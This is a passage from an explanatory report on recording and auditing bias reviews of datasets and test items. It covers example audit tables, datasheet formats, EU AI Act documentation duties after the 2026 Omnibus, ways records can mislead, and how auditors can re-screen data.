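| Reviewer R12 | Researcher on ageing, same training. Before: remove ("treats a stereotype as fact"). After: remove |
| Third reader R03 | Test designer, did not know the votes: "good test of a false premise, wrong for this set" |
| Disposition | Relabel as a false-premise test and move to that set, 12 November |
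| Override | R03 overruled the detector's suggestion, for the reason above |
| Screened again | Counts of age prompts in both sets, 13 November |
| Denominator | 1,000 prompts, 132 with a flag; two people read all 1,000 |

An auditor could question several of these entries. The detector caught 40% of the faulty prompts about age and 69% of the others, so a missing flag on an age prompt is weak evidence that the prompt is sound. The two reviewers never agreed, which nobody would know if the developer had saved only the disposition. The auditor might also ask whether a test designer is too inclined to find a use for every prompt.

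Most entries in the table are the same for every prompt, and software can fill them in. Reviewers only have to type their verdicts and reasons. An unflagged prompt needs one line, with its score and the codes of the people who read it.

### A summary for a dataset

Nobody will read a record for each comment in a large dataset, so the developer also needs a summary table. This invented example covers 10,000 forum comments that the developer sorted by subject using a word list. Reviewers read every flagged comment and a random sample of the others. A "fault" is a wrong label or a comment that the codebook excludes.

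| | Disability | Religion | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | 12 | 800 | 9,188 | 10,000 |
| Unreadable, set aside | 0 | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Flagged | 6 | 240 | 754 | 1,000 |
| Faults among flagged comments | 3 | 60 | 237 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 555 | 8,399 | 8,960 |
| Unflagged comments in the sample | 6 | 100 | 294 | 400 |
| Faults in the sample | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Relabelled | 3 | 50 | 120 | 173 |
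| Removed | 1 | 14 | 120 | 135 |
| Added after a separate screen | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Released | 211 | 781 | 9,033 | 10,025 |

An outsider can first check that the released total equals the 10,000 collected, minus 40 and 135, plus 200, which it does.

An auditor can also use the table to calculate figures that the developer may not have. In the sample, 4% of the unflagged comments about religion had a fault, which implies about 22 faults among all 555 unflagged comments about religion. The detector therefore caught about 60 of 82 faults, or 73%. It caught the same share in comments about neither subject, but it wrongly flagged about 25% of the acceptable comments about religion and only 6% of those about neither subject. About 100 faults probably remain in the released data, though with such small samples the true number could be twice that.

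The summary should also list decisions that leave the data unchanged. Díaz and colleagues suggest several, such as stating which uses the dataset is unsuitable for, writing licence terms, and limiting who can have a copy.

### Datasheets, data cards and metadata

Dataset makers already have standard formats for describing their data. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru and colleagues, 2021) lists questions about why the makers created a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and how people should use, distribute and maintain it. Data cards, which researchers at Google described in 2022, are shorter structured summaries for readers with different levels of expertise. Croissant, a 2024 format from the industry group MLCommons, puts such information into fields that software can read. An optional extension adds fields for known biases and for information about the people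 who labelled the data.

| Format | Good for | Weakness in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Explaining reasons and history | Hard to compare across datasets or check by program |
| Data card | A quick view of purpose and limits | Often too brief for repeating a screen |
| Machine-readable metadata | Finding missing entries in thousands of datasets | An entry can be present but vague or wrong |

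All three describe a dataset as a whole, so developers should link them to the full audit record if they want an outsider to be able to challenge single decisions.

Many dataset makers leave such forms incomplete. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined 7,433 dataset cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had a card with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. The section on considerations for using the data, where biases should be described, had the smallest share of the text. The completion figures count any section with content, whether or not the content is true, so they probably overstate the quality of the cards.

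Lack of effort is one reason for poor documentation, but Díaz and colleagues cite research in which people who work with data found it hard to understand why documentation was necessary, how to write it and what to include.

### Automatic rejection records

Software can write part of the record as it screens, as von Davier proposes in *The Computational Assessment Stack* (2026). The paper describes how a test maker could keep the definition of what the test measures, the test specification and every item in one linked database.

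The paper follows four invented items for a reading test at an intermediate level. Before anyone reads an item, a program checks it against four rules:

1. The item has exactly one answer marked as correct.
2. It has a link to at least one official description of the level.
3. Its type of text is one that the specification permits at that level.
4. It targets at least one skill in the current definition of the construct.

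One item uses an academic abstract, which the specification doesn't permit, and has no link to an official description. The program rejects it and records the two broken rules and the versions of the construct definition and specification in force. The versions are necessary because the same item might pass after the test maker revises the specification.

None of the four rules concerns bias, but a test maker could add some that do. The ETS advice against using the letter A as a variable would be easy to enforce, and the program would cite it in the rejection record. Rules about meaning are much harder to enforce. Von Davier stresses that the program checks form and not substance, so it can confirm that an item has one marked answer but not that the answer is right. An item could likewise be correctly linked to a construct and still depend on knowing the length of a kilometre.

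A poorly written rule can also accept a blank field. If the third rule only compared the type of text with a list of permitted types, an item with no type would pass, so the program also has to require an entry. In fairness reviews, software should likewise treat an empty verdict as missing, not as a pass.

The linked database would also help after a field test. If an item shows differential item functioning (DIF), the test maker can search for other items it admitted on the same grounds and check whether they share the problem. That search would take much longer with separate documents.

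Von Davier also sketches a record for a test taker's result. The test taker in the example counts as having reached the required level in one skill because the estimated probability is 0.87 and the rule requires 0.80. But the score itself, 0.82, has a 95% interval from 0.51 to 0.97. An auditor can use the record to check the result, but the record doesn't make the result precise. Similarly, a team could fully document a fairness review that was done poorly.

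All the items and numbers in the paper are hypothetical, and von Davier hasn't tested whether auditors find more mistakes with such records. The paper also leaves open how to audit decisions that AI agents make.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The EU AI Act requires some of this documentation from companies that develop "high-risk" AI systems, but the main duties don't yet apply as of December 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the act to postpone them. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were due to apply on 2 August. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, attributes the delay to a lack of technical standards and of national authorities to enforce the rules.

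| Rule | Whom it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 10 and 11, with Annex IV | High-risk systems in listed fields, such as education and employment | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 10 and 11, with Annex IV | High-risk systems under EU product-safety law | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
| Article 4a, on sensitive data | Anyone who develops or uses an AI system and meets its conditions | In force as a permission, not a duty |
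| Annex XI | Developers of general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2025 |

*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that employment and education fall under the 2027 date. Systems on the market by then are exempt until their developers change the design significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The act regulates AI systems, so it doesn't cover a school exam that people write and mark without AI.

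Article 10 sets the rules for training, validation and test data. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, which includes the 2026 changes, developers must examine their data for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination. They must take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases, and they must identify gaps in the data. The data must also suit the place and the people the system is intended for.

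The article sets no numerical thresholds. Data must be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". The Commission's summary on the same page omits "to the best extent possible" and states that the data must be free of errors. The summary isn't binding, and a developer who relied on it would be aiming for a standard that no large dataset could meet.

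Article 11 requires technical documentation, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what it must contain. The list includes:

- datasheets that describe where the training data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and cleaned them
- the measures used to test for "potentially discriminatory impacts"
- test logs, and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed
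- the system's accuracy for specific groups of people

The Omnibus left Annex IV unchanged, but smaller companies will be able to give the same information on a simplified form. *TechOps* (2025) offers templates for the full documentation.

Annex IV covers much of what an audit record needs, but it doesn't explicitly require reviewers' qualifications, the reasons behind individual flags, or the number of items the team rejected. A developer could write something under every heading without giving an auditor enough information to repeat the screen.

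The biggest change for bias screening is the wider permission to use sensitive data. European data protection law normally bars companies from processing "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age aren't special categories, so a developer who only counts men and women doesn't need this permission. The original act let developers of high-risk systems use special-category data to find and correct bias. The Omnibus moved that rule to a new Article 4a and extended it to companies that use high-risk systems and to the developers and users of other AI systems.

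To use the data, the developer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not work. It must protect the data, document who has access, prevent other parties from accessing it, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the storage period ends. It must also record why using the data was strictly necessary.

*Annex XI*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's unofficial copy of the law, already requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to document how they filtered their training data and, where applicable, their methods for detecting identifiable biases. Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* introduces a form that brings the required information together. Annex XI demands far less than Annex IV, and it doesn't require figures on how well the methods worked.

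The documentation goes to regulators, not to the public. Under the Omnibus, national bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain it through the market surveillance authority in a machine-readable format. The EU's AI Office supervises systems that are part of very large online platforms and, with some exceptions, systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. For these systems, it can inspect offices, copy records and order a company to keep its data and documents. According to the *AI Act Update* from FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, the Office's full powers of investigation begin on 2 August 2026.

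### Professional standards

Test makers have had their own documentation rules for longer. Under the 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, they should document the steps they took during development to provide evidence of fairness, reliability and validity. When experts review items, the test maker should document their qualifications, experience and demographic characteristics, and the instructions and training they received. The standards are more specific about reviewers than Annex IV, but they are professional guidance, and no regulator inspects the records as the AI Office can.

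IEEE 7003-2024, a voluntary standard on algorithmic bias from an international association of engineers, calls for developers to keep a "bias profile", a running record of how they considered bias over the life of a system. The profile includes whom the system affects, how well the data represent those people and what risks the developers found. Starting it at the design stage has an advantage over writing a report just before release, because later decisions can't easily replace earlier ones in the record.

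Neither document replaces the detailed record, because a developer could describe a panel's training at length without knowing which members objected to a prompt.

### How records mislead

A record can mislead even if every statement in it is true. The simplest way to produce such a record is to keep only the results that passed. Suppose a team's rule is to release a dataset if a random sample of 30 comments contains no faults. If 5% of the comments are faulty, a sample has a 21% chance of passing. But if the team takes up to five samples and stops at the first clean one, the dataset's chance of release rises to 70%. An auditor who sees only the clean sample can't tell that there were others.

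The remedy is to write down and date the plan before the first run, as the Qistas researchers did with their hypotheses, and to number every run, including the failed ones.

If a team keeps records only for the material it accepts, nobody can check whether it removed too much. Dodge and colleagues could find out what C4's word list had removed only because they could rebuild the dataset without that filter. A developer who deletes both the rejected texts and the list of them makes such a study impossible.

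Changing the threshold after the detector has run can hide a shortage of reviewers. Suppose a detector flags 194 of 1,000 prompts, the team has time to read only 60, and someone raises the threshold until only 60 are flagged. The final report can truthfully state that people read every flagged prompt, even though nobody reviewed the other 134 that were originally flagged. Thresholds sometimes need to change, so the record should include the old and new values, the date, the reason and the number of items affected.

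A developer can also make a detector look more accurate than it is by trying many thresholds on one set of labelled texts and reporting the error rates at the best one. Those rates will be too low, much as the rewritten prompts in the ETS study did better on the texts used to tune them than on new ones. The developer should record which texts it used to choose the threshold and report the error rates on different texts.

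Signatures are weak evidence of careful review. Annex IV requires them, and they identify who is responsible, but a manager can sign a report without opening a single item. Better evidence includes each reviewer's written reasons, the verdicts they recorded before the discussion, and the time they spent. A reviewer who passes 400 items in 20 minutes spends an average of three seconds on each, which is too little to read most of them. Longer times don't prove that a reviewer was careful, because a page can stay open while the reviewer is away.

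Reasons can be empty as well. If 300 records contain the same sentence, "reviewed for bias, no concerns", the reviewers probably pasted it.

### What an auditor can test

An auditor who has the material and the record can repeat part of the screen. A reasonable order is:

1. Check that the file fingerprints match and that the totals add up.
2. Run the detector again with the recorded version and threshold, and compare the flags.
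3. Draw random samples from each pile: accepted without a flag, accepted despite a flag, edited, relabelled and removed.
4. Have new reviewers judge the samples with the same codebook, without knowing the original decisions.
5. Compare the two sets of decisions, and ask the developer to explain the differences.

An auditor who reruns a word list or a fixed classifier should get the same flags as the original screen. A language model may answer differently from one run to the next, so the auditor should run it several times and check how often the flags change. If the model is no longer available, the auditor can't use a newer one to confirm the old flags, because models often disagree even when given the same instructions.

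Suppose the developer claims that no more than 1% of accepted comments have a fault, and the auditor's reviewers find nine faulty comments in a random sample of 300. If the true rate were 1%, the auditor would expect three, and the chance of finding nine or more would be about 0.4%. Either the claim is wrong or the auditor's reviewers are stricter than the developer's.

If the auditor's reviewers and the original reviewers judge some comments differently, the auditor can look for the cause by checking how often the original reviewers disagreed with each other. If they disagreed on 3% of comments, nine differences in 300 may reflect ordinary variation in judgement. The auditor can also have both sets of reviewers judge new comments whose faults are already known. If the original reviewers miss many of these faults, the differences are more likely to come from errors in the first screen.

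The auditor has to weight each sample's error rate by the size of the pile it came from. In the forum example, a 10% error rate among the 135 removed comments would mean about 14 mistakes, while a 2% error rate among the 9,000 accepted ones would mean 180. The rule of three applies to any pile whose sample contains no errors.

Re-screening tests whether the developer applied its criteria consistently, not whether the criteria were good. If the codebook has no entry on regional slang, the new reviewers may pass the same faulty items as the original reviewers. An auditor should therefore ask some reviewers to judge a sample without the codebook, including people from the groups most likely to notice what it omits.

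### Privacy and test security

The law that lets a developer use sensitive data to look for bias also makes the screening harder to audit, because Article 4a requires that other parties have no access to the data. Read literally, this would prevent a developer from giving a private auditor a file that links applicants to their ethnicity. The auditor could instead write a program that the developer runs on its own computers, and receive only the resulting counts.

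Article 18 requires the developer of a high-risk system to keep the technical documentation for ten years, but the developer must delete the sensitive data much sooner. An auditor who arrives in the third year may therefore find a table of error rates by ethnic group and have no way to recalculate them. Before deleting the data, the developer should save the counts behind each rate and the code that produced them, and preferably have someone outside the team check the calculation.

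Even counts can identify people. If a table of job applicants lists one Sikh candidate in a small town, and the invitation rate for Sikhs is zero, colleagues will know that person was not invited. Developers often withhold counts below a minimum such as ten, but a reader can recover a single withheld count by subtracting the others from the total. The developer may therefore have to withhold a second count or merge some groups. Withholding and merging hide results for the smallest groups, which are often the ones an auditor most needs to see.

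Reviewers deserve privacy too. If a panel has one Muslim member, a public list of verdicts by religion reveals how that person voted. The developer can publish the panel's make-up in broad terms and give the auditor each reviewer's verdicts under a code, as in the sample record.

Test makers have to keep their questions secret, because anyone who has seen a question in advance has an advantage. An auditor can read the questions still in use in a secure room under a confidentiality agreement, while the public sees the codebook, the totals and some retired questions. The retired questions may not be typical, so the auditor rather than the test maker should choose which ones to publish.

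Once prompts for testing AI systems are on the web, developers may train models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the models may then do well on those prompts without being any fairer. A benchmark's makers can publish some of the prompts and keep the rest private for auditors.

A fingerprint reveals almost nothing about a large file, so a test maker can publish the fingerprint of its complete audit record on the day the screen ends and keep the record confidential. An auditor can later confirm that nobody has altered the record since that day, but not that the test maker recorded the screen honestly.
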